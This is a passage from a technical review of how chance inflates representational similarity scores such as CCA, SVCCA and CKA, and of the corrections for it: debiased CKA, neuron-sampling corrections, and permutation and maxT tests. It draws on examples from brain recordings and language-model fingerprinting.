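If this step keeps $k_1$ directions of one layer and $k_2$ of the other, the chance value of the average squared correlation becomes $\max(k_1,k_2)/(n-1)$. The formula is still exact, because shuffling the inputs doesn't change which directions the step keeps. Truncation lowers the chance value whenever it discards directions from the wider layer, but the value stays above zero.

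SVCCA's 99 percent variance threshold may discard very few directions. Consider a layer in which one direction carries half of the variance and 500 others share the rest equally. Its effective dimension is about 4, so two unrelated layers of this kind would have a chance CKA of 0.004 on 1,024 inputs. SVCCA has to keep 491 of the 501 directions to reach 99 percent of the variance, so its chance score, the average ρ, is about 0.62. Keeping only the top ten directions would reduce it to about 0.08.

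The chance score therefore depends on the threshold, and it can differ between models even at the same threshold. If a larger model needs more directions to reach 99 percent of the variance, its chance score rises too. The same applies when researchers use SVCCA on features from sparse autoencoders. Readers could calculate the chance score if papers reported n and the number of directions kept.

In the noise experiments by Gröger and colleagues, SVCCA scores hardly changed with width. They attribute this to their version of SVCCA, which first projects each representation onto a small, fixed number of dimensions. Their finding doesn't apply to the 99 percent rule. When there are many inputs and the noise has equal variance in every direction, that rule keeps about 99 percent of the directions, so the chance score grows with width almost as fast as for ordinary CCA.

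Keeping only a few directions may also discard information that the two networks share. Truncation did not make SVCCA reliable at matching layers either. With the 99 percent rule, SVCCA found the right layer 9.9 percent of the time, and Kornblith and colleagues tried several other thresholds without recovering the layer structure.

### Projection weighting

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, kept all the directions but gave them unequal weights. They had noticed that many canonical correlations between a layer and its final state keep changing long after the network's performance has settled. A plain average counts these unstable directions as much as the stable ones, so they expected it to understate similarity. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces it with

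$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j|\langle h_i, x_j\rangle| ,$$

where $h_i$ is the i-th canonical direction in X, written as a vector over the inputs, and $x_j$ is the j-th column of X. Directions that account for more of the layer's activity receive more weight.

Morcos and colleagues compared pairs of artificial 200-neuron layers on 2,000 data points. Each pair shared between 20 and 199 signal directions, and weaker, independent noise filled the rest. As the number of shared directions fell, PWCCA stayed largely stable, while the unweighted average of the CCA correlations dropped sharply.

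But chance also raises the plain average in this test. With 20 shared directions out of 200, the average would be 0.10 if the noise directions were uncorrelated. By the null distribution above, the other 180 correlate at about 0.26 on average, which raises the plain average to about 0.33. PWCCA gives these chance correlations less weight because the noise is weak. When two representations share nothing, all the correlations are due to chance, and PWCCA only averages them with different weights.

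When both layers are at least as wide as the sample, all the canonical correlations are one, so reweighting them can't change their average. In noise experiments by Gröger and colleagues, PWCCA approached its maximum as the width passed the number of inputs. They computed the weights somewhat differently, but the argument holds for any weights.

Morcos and colleagues controlled for size in one of their main experiments, which found that wider networks learn more similar representations. They drew a random subset of 128 filters from the final layer of every network, so all comparisons had the same chance score. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that score was an average ρ² of only about 0.003, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. They also described Bartlett's test, a classical method for deciding how many canonical correlations exceed what random data would produce, but left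 it for later work because it took a lot of computation.

### How many samples stable CCA needs

Researchers who relate brain scans to behavior have studied this problem in more detail because they use CCA on hundreds of variables and can rarely recruit thousands of participants. They usually report the first correlation, which chance inflates most, and interpret the weights that define its two directions.

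Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, simulated data with a known correlation and measured how well CCA recovered it. For a true correlation of 0.3, they needed about 50 samples per feature, counting the features on both sides, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the relationship and to keep the errors in its estimated strength and weights below 10 percent. A typical study in the field has about five samples per feature.

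Helmer and colleagues then collected 100 CCA results from 31 publications. The number of samples per feature alone predicted the reported correlations with an R² of 0.83, even though the studies used different brain measures and populations. Most of the reported values were compatible with true correlations anywhere between zero and about 0.5. Helmer and colleagues note that selective reporting may have added to the inflation, but the close fit suggests that sample size largely determined the published numbers.

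Helmer and colleagues show the effect of sample size in two large datasets, with the brain and behavioral data each reduced to 100 components. With 948 people from the Human Connectome Project, unrelated data of this shape would have a first canonical correlation of about 0.61. A permutation test still found a significant relationship, but the weights changed greatly between non-overlapping groups of participants. With 20,000 people from the UK Biobank, the chance correlation falls to about 0.14. The measured correlation settled near 0.5, and the weights were almost the same in separate groups. A significant CCA result can therefore reflect a real relationship even when the directions that researchers interpret are mostly noise.

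*Mapping brain-behavior space relationships along the psychosis spectrum* reports a first correlation of 0.85 between 180 brain measures and 36 symptom measures, and concludes that the solution was not reproducible at the study's sample size. If the same numbers of variables were unrelated, the first correlation would be about 0.86 with 400 participants and 0.79 with 500. A review, *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders*, found that most of the studies it covered did not have even ten participants per feature.

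Cross-validation is a check that doesn't rely on a formula. Researchers find the directions in one part of the data and compute their correlation in another part, whose noise didn't affect which directions were chosen. In simulations by Helmer and colleagues, cross-validation underestimated the true correlation by about as much as the ordinary method overestimated it, so the two estimates together give a rough range.

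Inputs for artificial networks are much easier to obtain than participants for brain studies, but the layers are also wider. Two layers of width 4,096 have 8,192 features in total, so 50 samples per feature would require about 410,000 inputs. Strongly related layers need fewer, because the required sample falls steeply as the true correlation rises. But comparisons of language and image models commonly use 1,024 inputs, which would be far too few for CCA on layers of that width. Every canonical correlation would equal 1 regardless of what the models had learned.

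## Corrected estimators of CKA and what they changed

Changing the formula cannot fix CCA when a layer has more neurons than the sample has inputs. CKA is easier to correct because its inflated chance score comes from terms that compare an input with itself, which a better estimator can omit. Under the corrected score, some published kinds of similarity disappear and others barely change. The correction does not address the separate problem of recording too few neurons, which makes similarity look too low.

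### Leaving out the self-comparisons

The numerator of CKA estimates a quantity known as the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. If the subscripts 1 to 4 stand for different inputs drawn at random, and K and L are the Gram matrices before centering, then

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \mathbb{E}[K_{12}L_{12}] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[K_{12}L_{13}] + \mathbb{E}[K_{12}L_{34}].$$

The first term is large when pairs of inputs that are similar in one representation are also similar in the other. The other two terms center it by subtracting the part that comes from the average level of similarity, or from individual inputs that are similar to all the others.

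Ordinary CKA estimates each term by averaging over all combinations of inputs, including those where the same input appears twice. In the first term, these repeated combinations give the products $K_{ii}L_{ii}$ of diagonal entries, which cause the inflation.

Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, averaged over distinct inputs only. They had no interest in comparing networks and wanted a way to choose the variables that best predict a label. Summing directly over every set of four distinct inputs would take far too long, but three simpler sums are enough. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let $r_i$ and $s_i$ be the sums of their i-th rows. Then

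$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}L_{ij} - \frac{2\sum_i r_i s_i}{n-2} + \frac{\sum_i r_i\,\sum_j s_j}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right].$$

The first term sums $K_{ij}L_{ij}$ over all pairs of different inputs. The second multiplies each input's total similarity to the others in X by its total in Y, then sums these products. The last multiplies the sum of all entries of $\tilde K$ by the sum of all entries of $\tilde L$.

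The odd-looking constants are there because these sums still contain some repeats. Multiplying the two overall sums, for instance, includes cases where both pairs have an input in common. Subtracting the repeats produces further copies of the first sum, and its coefficients add up to the factor in front of the bracket:

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}+\frac{2}{n(n-1)(n-2)}+\frac{2}{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}=\frac{1}{n(n-3)} .$$

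The estimator therefore needs at least four inputs. Song and colleagues proved that its average over random samples equals the true HSIC, however small the sample. Papers on neural networks usually cite the journal version, *Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization* (2012).

Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, arrived at an equivalent form while studying tables of distances. They changed the centering step instead. Their "U-centered" matrix has zeros on the diagonal, and its other entries are

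$$K^U_{ij} = \tilde K_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}\tilde K_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k}\tilde K_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}\tilde K_{kl}.$$

Ordinary centering subtracts row and column means, which divide by n. The divisors n − 2 and n − 1 make every row sum to zero even though the diagonal is empty. The unbiased HSIC is then the sum of $K^U_{ij}L^U_{ij}$ over all entries, divided by n(n − 3). Murphy and colleagues report that Kornblith and colleagues substituted this form into CKA in an updated version of their 2019 paper. The result is debiased CKA:

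$$\mathrm{CKA}_{deb} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_u(L,L)}} = \frac{\langle K^U, L^U\rangle_F}{\|K^U\|_F\,\|L^U\|_F}.$$

Corrected CKA is still the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities between inputs, but the tables no longer include each input's similarity to itself. All three HSIC terms need the correction. If we corrected only the numerator, two identical noise representations of width 1,024 would score about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs instead of 1, because half of the uncorrected denominator comes from the diagonal.

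Székely and Rizzo show that when all distances between inputs are exactly equal, the U-centered matrix is all zeros. Debiased CKA therefore excludes the agreement due to equal distances, which raises the ordinary CKA score of very wide noise, and compares only departures from equal distances.

### Chance scores and negative values

For debiased CKA, the average over all shuffles of one representation's inputs is exactly zero. As with ordinary CKA, shuffling leaves the denominator unchanged, but the off-diagonal entries of $L^U$ sum to zero, so each position has an average of zero. Shi and colleagues also give the variance:

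$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CKA}_{deb} = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \frac{2}{n(n-3)} .$$

Counting dimensions explains the variance. A symmetric n × n table with an empty diagonal has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, and requiring all n rows to sum to zero removes n of them, leaving n(n − 3)/2. The average squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is one divided by the number of dimensions, and shuffling the inputs gives the same average. The standard deviation is therefore 0.007 with 200 inputs and 0.0014 with 1,024.

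Neither formula contains the width or the effective dimension, so layers that differ greatly in either have the same average chance score and the same spread. However, the shape of the distribution of chance scores does vary. If one direction dominates both representations, shuffled scores can't fall much below −1/n but can rise many times further above zero, so a cutoff of two standard deviations isn't a reliable test.

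Debiased CKA scores for unrelated representations average zero, so they must often be negative. Scores can in principle range from −1 to 1, and a slightly negative score just means that the sample shows no similarity. Replacing negative scores with zero before averaging would bring back a small upward bias.

The correction matters less with large samples. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compares layers of width 1,024 and 2,048 on 25,000 inputs, and its shuffled pairs have a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054. With that many inputs, even ordinary CKA would be no more than about 0.08 for isotropic noise of those widths.

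Correcting the bias matters more with small batches. Activations from a large dataset may not fit in memory, so *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) computes the HSIC terms on small batches and averages them before dividing. With the ordinary estimator, every batch would be inflated as any small sample is, and averaging wouldn't reduce the inflation. With the unbiased estimator, the result doesn't depend on the batch size.

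### Why the ratio can still be biased

A CKA estimate can still be biased when its numerator and both normalizing terms are unbiased, because the numerator is divided by the square root of the terms' product. Suppose the numerator and one normalizing term are always exact, but the other term is 10 percent too high in half of all samples and 10 percent too low in the other half. That term's errors average to zero, but the estimate is 0.953 times the true score when the term is too high and 1.054 times when it is too low, an average of 0.4 percent too high.

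Chun, Canatar and colleagues work out the general case in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. Divide the estimated numerator and the two normalizing terms by their true values, and call the results x, a and b. If each estimate is unbiased, then to second order

$$\frac{\text{average score}}{\text{true score}} \approx 1+\tfrac38\,(v_a+v_b)+\tfrac14\,c_{ab}-\tfrac12\,(c_{xa}+c_{xb}),$$

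where v is the variance of one term and c the covariance of two. The variances push the score up. If a sample that inflates the numerator also inflates the normalizing terms, the covariances with x push it down.

None of this affects the permutation average, because shuffling leaves a and b unchanged, but it matters when the representations are related and we draw new inputs. The remaining bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the simulations and recordings that Chun and colleagues analyzed, it was much smaller than the bias from recording few neurons. Averaging the HSIC terms over several independent samples before dividing reduces it further.

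### The modified RV coefficient

Smilde and colleagues had already corrected the score for use on gene-expression tables. Their modified RV coefficient deletes the diagonal of each Gram matrix and then takes the cosine between the two matrices. When Murphy and colleagues simulated random matrices, both this coefficient and debiased CKA stayed near zero. They preferred debiased CKA for the rest of their work because it also allows nonlinear similarity measures.

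The two aren't equivalent in very small samples. If researchers center the columns first, every row of the Gram matrix sums to zero with the diagonal included. Deleting the diagonal then leaves off-diagonal entries with a negative average, and two unrelated tables share that pattern. For isotropic noise of equal width the chance score becomes roughly

$$\frac{d}{n^2+d},$$

compared with d/(n + d) for the ordinary version. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 columns this is only 0.001. But with 20 tissue samples and 10,000 genes it is above 0.95. U-centering avoids the problem because it makes the rows sum to zero after the diagonal has gone.

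### How far the correction moves a score

The raw and debiased scores have a simple relationship when all inputs lie equally far from the center of each representation. Each centered Gram matrix then splits into its U-centered part and a multiple of the matrix for n equidistant points, and the two parts are perpendicular. Multiplying out gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} = c + \mathrm{CKA}_{deb}\sqrt{\Big(1-\frac{\nu_X}{n-1}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{\nu_Y}{n-1}\Big)}, \qquad c=\frac{\sqrt{\nu_X\nu_Y}}{n-1},$$

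where c is the chance score of ordinary CKA and ν is effective dimension. If the effective dimensions are equal, this becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{deb} = \frac{\mathrm{CKA}-c}{1-c}.$$

Debiased CKA is then the fraction of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. The formula is only approximate for real activations, which vary in length, but it helps explain the results below.

### Brain recordings in the true and shuffled order

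Murphy and colleagues tested the correction on a standard kind of neuroscience comparison. The THINGS project recorded people's brain activity while they looked at photographs of everyday objects, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects magnetic fields outside the head. Murphy and colleagues compared recordings from three participants per method with two image networks trained on the same photographs, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S, the second of which imitates the stages of the visual system. The fMRI comparison used one image from each of 720 object categories, and the MEG comparison used one from each of 1,854.

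They computed both versions of CKA with the images in their true order, with the brain responses shuffled across images, and with random numbers in place of the responses. For the main comparison they used V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 39 MEG sensors over the back of the head, from 100 to 150 milliseconds after the image appeared.

Ordinary CKA was high even for random numbers. With real recordings, it rose from the early layers of both networks to the later ones, but it rose in the same way after shuffling, so the rise does not show where the networks resemble the brain. For fMRI, ordinary CKA was slightly higher in the true order than in the shuffled one, while for MEG it was the same in both. Debiased CKA was slightly positive for fMRI in the true order and zero for MEG, the shuffled data and the random numbers.

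The same analysis covered nine visual areas, from V1 to regions that respond to faces, places and bodies. In every area, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the true order than for the shuffled one. Debiased CKA recovered a pattern that neuroscientists had already found with other methods, in which early visual areas match early network layers best and later areas match later layers. The scores were small, but with 720 images the standard deviation of shuffled scores is about 0.002, so a small score can still be far above chance.

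Murphy and colleagues also shuffled only part of the data. For V1, the scores for the first layers of ResNet-18 fell gradually as more images were shuffled. For the left parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes, the amount of shuffling made no difference to either version of the score, so the ordinary score reflected no measurable agreement about particular images.

The brain areas also differ in size, which makes their raw scores even harder to compare. V1 had an average of 997 voxels (the small volumes that fMRI measures), and the left face area had 112. For isotropic noise with those voxel counts and 720 images, the chance score with any given network layer would be about twice as high for V1 as for the left face area.

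Ordinary CKA gave different scores to shuffled brain recordings and to random numbers, even when the random numbers had the same mean and spread in each voxel. Murphy and colleagues suggest that CKA responds to a general pattern typical of brain recordings. A simpler explanation comes from the permutation formula, in which the average score of shuffled data depends only on the two effective dimensions and n. Recordings whose voxels vary together have a lower effective dimension than independent noise. The formula would also explain why scores for shuffled data rise across layers, since the brain data stay fixed and only the layer's effective dimension can change.

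The networks and the MEG signals may still have something in common despite the MEG result. Murphy and colleagues tried one way of cleaning the recordings and expect that other methods, or more data, would make shared structure easier to find.

### Can CKA show that one language model derives from another?

Anyone with a language model's weights can train it a little further and release it under a new name. Model fingerprinting tries to detect this. One method, REEF, feeds 200 questions to the original model and the suspect model, then uses CKA to compare their activations for the last token at layer 18. It treats a score below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated.

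Two hundred inputs are very few for layers thousands of units wide. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first compared two tables of independent random numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. Ordinary CKA was 0.976, and debiased CKA was 0.001.

They then collected the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven open models, including Llama-3.1-8b, Mistral-7b and three sizes of Qwen. This gave 7 related pairs and 84 unrelated ones.

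| Average score | Unrelated pairs | Related pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CKA | 0.718 | 0.843 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.646 | 0.801 |

The correction changed these scores far less than it changed the scores of random numbers. Both columns fit the conversion formula above with a chance score of about 0.2, which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 40 on 200 inputs. Real activations at this layer therefore had a much smaller bias than noise of the same width, and most of the similarity between unrelated models was real.

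Real similarity doesn't identify a model's source. Every unrelated pair had an ordinary CKA score above 0.5, and scores for related and unrelated pairs still overlapped after debiasing. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7b, so no threshold could classify both pairs correctly.

In a larger test with 56 candidate models, REEF's threshold accepted all 98 related pairs but also all 672 unrelated ones. The alternative Tang and colleagues propose, which doesn't use CKA, separated the two groups completely at the same threshold. It records how strongly each layer changes the activations and how far they have moved from their starting point.

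Training explains part of the similarity between unrelated models. Debiased CKA between the base versions of the seven models ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46. That is still about 65 standard deviations above the average for shuffled inputs, so questions with similar activations in one untrained network tend to have similar activations in another. Both networks process the same text, and their activations preserve some of its structure.

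### Too few neurons make similarity look too low

Debiased CKA doesn't correct for the neurons that a brain recording misses. Chun and colleagues show that these missing neurons bias the score downwards, for a reason similar to the problem with the diagonal.

Take a population whose neurons all have variance one, and suppose we record Q of them at random. Each entry of the Gram matrix, divided by Q, is an average over the recorded neurons:

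$$K_{ij} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{Q}\phi_{i\alpha}\phi_{j\alpha},$$

where $\phi_{i\alpha}$ is the response of neuron α to input i. The normalizing terms of CKA square these entries, which multiplies every neuron by every neuron. In Q of the $Q^2$ products, a neuron meets itself. Averaged over inputs, those products equal 1, while products of two different neurons average 1/γ, where γ is the effective dimension of the whole population over unlimited inputs. The expected square is therefore

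$$\frac{1}{Q}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{Q}\Big)\frac{1}{\gamma} = \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(1+\frac{\gamma-1}{Q}\Big).$$

The numerator of CKA multiplies neurons of one population by neurons of the other, so no neuron meets itself there. An unbiased numerator over inflated normalizing terms gives a score that is too low:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CKA}_{deb} \approx \frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\big(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{Q_X}\big)\big(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{Q_Y}\big)}} .$$

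The table applies this formula to two populations with identical representations and an effective dimension of 50. Their true CKA is 1.

| Neurons recorded | Both populations sampled | One population complete |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

More images would not raise any of these scores. Besides correcting for inputs, Chun and colleagues leave out the products of a neuron with itself and divide by Q(Q − 1) instead of $Q^2$. Their estimator needs each neuron's responses, because the entries of a Gram matrix are already sums over neurons.

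The test of the new estimator used recordings from two monkeys that viewed thousands of natural images, with about 1,000 electrodes per animal across three visual areas (V1, V4 and IT). When the electrodes from one area in one animal were split into separate groups, the true similarity between groups should have been 1 on average. The ordinary and debiased CKA scores were well below 1 and changed with the number of electrodes, while the new estimator stayed near 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, the new estimator gave a similarity of about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT.

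These values change the interpretation of comparisons with artificial networks. The best layers of ResNet-18 and CORnet-S match V1 more closely than they match IT, but the two monkeys' IT areas also resemble each other less than their V1 areas do, by a similar factor. Relative to the agreement between animals, the networks match V1, V4 and IT about equally well. For V4 and IT, the older estimators had not converged even when Chun and colleagues used every available electrode.

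Sampling too few neurons can also produce a spurious finding. Chun and colleagues used CKA to test whether a brain area represents two categories of object differently, taking a low score as a sign of separation. Debiased CKA suggested some separation even in V1, which responds to simple visual features. The new estimator gave values near 1 there, meaning no separation.

Kang, Canatar and Chung's *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* studies the same problem through the principal directions of the Gram matrix. With few neurons, the directions computed from the recording differ from those of the full population. Directions that carry much of the variance remain recognizable, but weaker ones mix with one another until they are not. The sample size determines how much variance a direction must carry to remain recognizable.

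Their correction assumes that the variances of the full population's directions fall off as a power law. It estimates the rate of decline from the recording, calculates how much each direction should have mixed with the others, and searches for the original overlaps that best explain the observed ones. In simulations with identical populations and only about 20 neurons, the corrected score was close to 1. The method can recover only the strongest directions, but these matter most for CKA.

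Kang and colleagues also built an example in which missing neurons reverse a ranking. One model shares the brain's three strongest directions, and another shares the next three and has the higher true SVCCA score. With 200 inputs and 30 neurons, the first model scores higher, because the weaker directions degrade faster as neurons are removed. The formula by Chun and colleagues suggests that such reversals should be less of a problem for debiased CKA, because when researchers compare several complete networks with the same recording, all the scores shrink by the same factor on average. In comparisons between brain areas, the scores can shrink by different factors, since both the effective dimension and the number of neurons differ.

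### Why one correction can't replace the other

Murphy and colleagues took the zero scores of unrelated random matrices as evidence that debiased CKA doesn't depend on the number of features. Chun and colleagues object that this independence holds only when the true similarity is zero. Missing neurons multiply the score by a factor below one, which leaves a score of zero unchanged, so a test on unrelated data can't reveal this bias.

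The input correction estimates the score we would get by showing the same neurons unlimited inputs, and the neuron correction estimates the score we would get by recording the whole population from which the neurons came. For a complete layer of an artificial network, the input correction is enough, and adding the neuron correction would estimate the score of a hypothetical larger layer. Brain recordings usually need both, but the neuron correction assumes that the recorded neurons are a random sample of the population, which may not be true for an array of neighboring electrodes.

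### Related corrections for RSA

Representational similarity analysis correlates only the distances between different inputs, so it already leaves out the diagonal. The correlation also subtracts the average distance, so the score averages exactly zero over all shuffles. Researchers have developed separate corrections for the problems that remain.

Measurement noise makes distances too large. If two images evoke identical responses in 100 voxels, and each measurement has a noise variance of one, their expected squared distance is 200 instead of zero. Noise that is equal for all images adds the same amount to every distance, which does little harm to a rank correlation. But images from the same scanning session may share noise, and the distances then partly reflect the schedule of the experiment. Cross-validated distances, which Walther and colleagues (2016) examined in *Reliability of dissimilarity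 measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis*, use two independent sets of measurements:

$$\hat\delta_{ij} = \big(x_i^{(1)}-x_j^{(1)}\big)\cdot\big(x_i^{(2)}-x_j^{(2)}\big).$$

A cross-validated distance uses two sets of data whose noise is unrelated, so the noise cancels on average. Like debiased CKA, the distance can be negative. An artificial network that gives the same activations every time doesn't need this correction for noise.

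Even with a good estimate of RSA, a result may not hold for other people and other images. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) estimate this uncertainty in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* by repeatedly resampling participants and images. Resampling both at once overestimates the uncertainty because it counts measurement noise more than once, so they correct the estimate by also resampling each separately and combining the results. They exclude distances between copies of the same image in a resampled set, since these would be artificially zero.

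The similarity of the inputs themselves can also raise both RSA and CKA. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels will have similar activations in almost any network, including an untrained one. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, remove this shared part by regression. If $K^0$ holds the similarities between the raw inputs, they replace each network's table K with

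$$K - \hat\alpha K^0,$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the regression coefficient of K on $K^0$, and compute the score from what is left. Debiasing can't do this, because the agreement is real and would persist with unlimited inputs. The adjustment might reduce scores like the 0.46 between untrained language models. But it removes only what is proportional to the chosen measure of input similarity, and for text there is no choice as obvious as comparing pixels.

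## Permutation tests and the choice of the best layer pair

A permutation test can estimate the chance value of any similarity score, whereas the derivation behind debiased CKA applies only to CKA. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. A permutation test can correct for this selection, which the single-pair formulas don't cover.

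### From shuffled scores to a calibrated score

Gröger and colleagues use the following procedure for two representations X and Y:

1. Compute the score $s_{\text{obs}}$ with the inputs in their true order.
2. Keep X fixed, put the rows of Y in a random order, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times.
3. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as $s_{\text{obs}}$. If there are b of them, the p-value is
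$$p = \frac{b+1}{K+1}.$$
4. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the observed one, from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$, where α is the accepted rate of false positives.

With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, τ is the 191st of 201 scores. An observed score above τ is then among the top ten, so its p-value is at most 10/201, just under 0.05. The calibrated score rescales the distance above the threshold:

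$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\ 0\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1. Suppose the observed CKA is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.52. The calibrated score is 0.08/0.48, or 0.17. If none of the 200 shuffled scores reaches 0.60, the p-value is 1/201, about 0.005.

Squaring every score in this example would not change the p-value, because squaring preserves the order of the scores, but it would lower the calibrated score from 0.17 to 0.12. Calibrated scores from different similarity measures are therefore not on a common scale, even though they all run from zero to one.

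The procedure takes little compute for CKA, RSA and neighbor overlap. Researchers compute each representation's table of similarities or neighbors once, and a shuffle only relabels its rows and columns. On an older consumer graphics card, Gröger and colleagues ran 200 shuffles per layer pair in 20 milliseconds for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for neighbor overlap. Their implementation of the CCA scores takes much longer because it repeats a matrix decomposition for every shuffle.

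### Why the p-value is never zero

It is tempting to use b/K as the p-value, since that is the share of shuffles that matched or beat the observed score. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this produces too many false positives. If there is no relationship, the observed score is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 scores, so b is equally likely to be any number from 0 to K. The probability that b/K is at most α is then

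$$\frac{\lfloor K\alpha\rfloor+1}{K+1}.$$

For α = 0.05, the false positive rate is 9.5 percent with 20 shuffles and 5.5 percent with 200. Adding one to both b and K lowers the rate to 5 percent or less. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) derives the same formula by counting the true order as one of the shuffles.

The error matters most when researchers run many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles per gene. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would have b/K equal to zero, and these would remain significant under any correction for multiple testing.

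The corrected formula also limits how small a p-value can get. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of models. A Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests, would require p-values below 0.00025, which takes at least 4,079 shuffles. They used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

### Taking the best of many layer pairs

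Comparing a 24-layer network with a 12-layer one gives 288 layer pairs, and the highest of 288 chance scores is higher than a typical one. To bound the difference, Gröger and colleagues assume that all M layer pairs have the same average chance score μ and that large deviations above it are at least as rare as in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability that any pair exceeds μ by t is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual pairs:

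$$P\big(\max s-\mu\ge t\big)\ \le\ M\,e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

The right-hand side falls below 1 only when t exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$, and then it drops very quickly. Integrating over t gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max s]\ \le\ \mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}.$$

The highest chance score grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, whether or not the layers are independent. For 288 pairs the bound is 3.7σ above μ, and doubling the depth of both networks raises it only to 4.0σ.

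The permutation test can account for the search by repeating it in every shuffle. For each of K shuffles, researchers draw one random order, apply it to all layers of the second network, recompute all M scores and keep only the highest. They use the K scores they kept to set the threshold and compute the p-value for the observed maximum. The statisticians Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described this method, called the maxT procedure, in 1993.

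Brain-imaging researchers use the same method to search thousands of locations. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on mapping nerve fibers, explains that the method works because a set of tests contains a false positive exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. Interpretability researchers can therefore apply the same threshold to each layer pair to find which ones exceed chance.

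Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't correct for selecting the best pair. With α = 0.05, about 14 of 288 unrelated pairs would exceed their own thresholds on average, and the maximum would come from one of them.

All layers must share the same random order because the layers of a network resemble one another. Suppose all 12 layers of the second network were identical. Only 24 of the 288 comparisons would then be different, and a shared order would keep that number at 24. If each layer had its own order, the shuffles would produce 288 different chance scores with a higher maximum, and the threshold would be too strict. *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies* notes that Westfall and Young's method keeps the correlations between tests.

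The procedure needs no formula for the chance value, so researchers can apply it to new scores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a score based on minimum spanning trees, using the same shuffled order for every layer and retaking the maximum over layer pairs after each shuffle. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and the score is the share of links that the trees of two representations have in common.

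### Layers with unequal chance scores

The bound assumes that all layer pairs have the same average chance score, which isn't true of ordinary CKA in real networks. With 1,024 inputs and effective dimensions of 20, chance scores have a standard deviation of 0.0014, so a search over 288 pairs would add at most about 0.005. The average can differ far more than that between layer pairs, because it rises with effective dimension. On the same inputs, it is 0.05 for a pair of layers with effective dimensions of 50 and 0.19 for a pair with effective dimensions of 190. If a search includes both pairs, the highest score in shuffled data will almost always come from the second pair.

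Shi and colleagues confirmed this in four families of language models, where the maxT threshold closely followed the largest average chance score of any layer pair. A threshold set this way can hide real similarity. In the example above, a score of 0.18 for the first pair would be more than three times its chance value but still below the threshold set by the second. The test remains valid, since it doesn't produce too many false positives when all layers are unrelated, but it is much less sensitive for some layers than for others. Shi and colleagues argue that this uneven sensitivity can reverse a trend with model size.

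Statisticians in brain imaging avoid the problem by choosing a statistic with the same chance distribution everywhere. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) describes such a statistic as crucial for exact control of false positives when the test uses the maximum. Neighbor overlap and debiased CKA nearly meet this requirement, because their average chance scores are the same for every layer pair.

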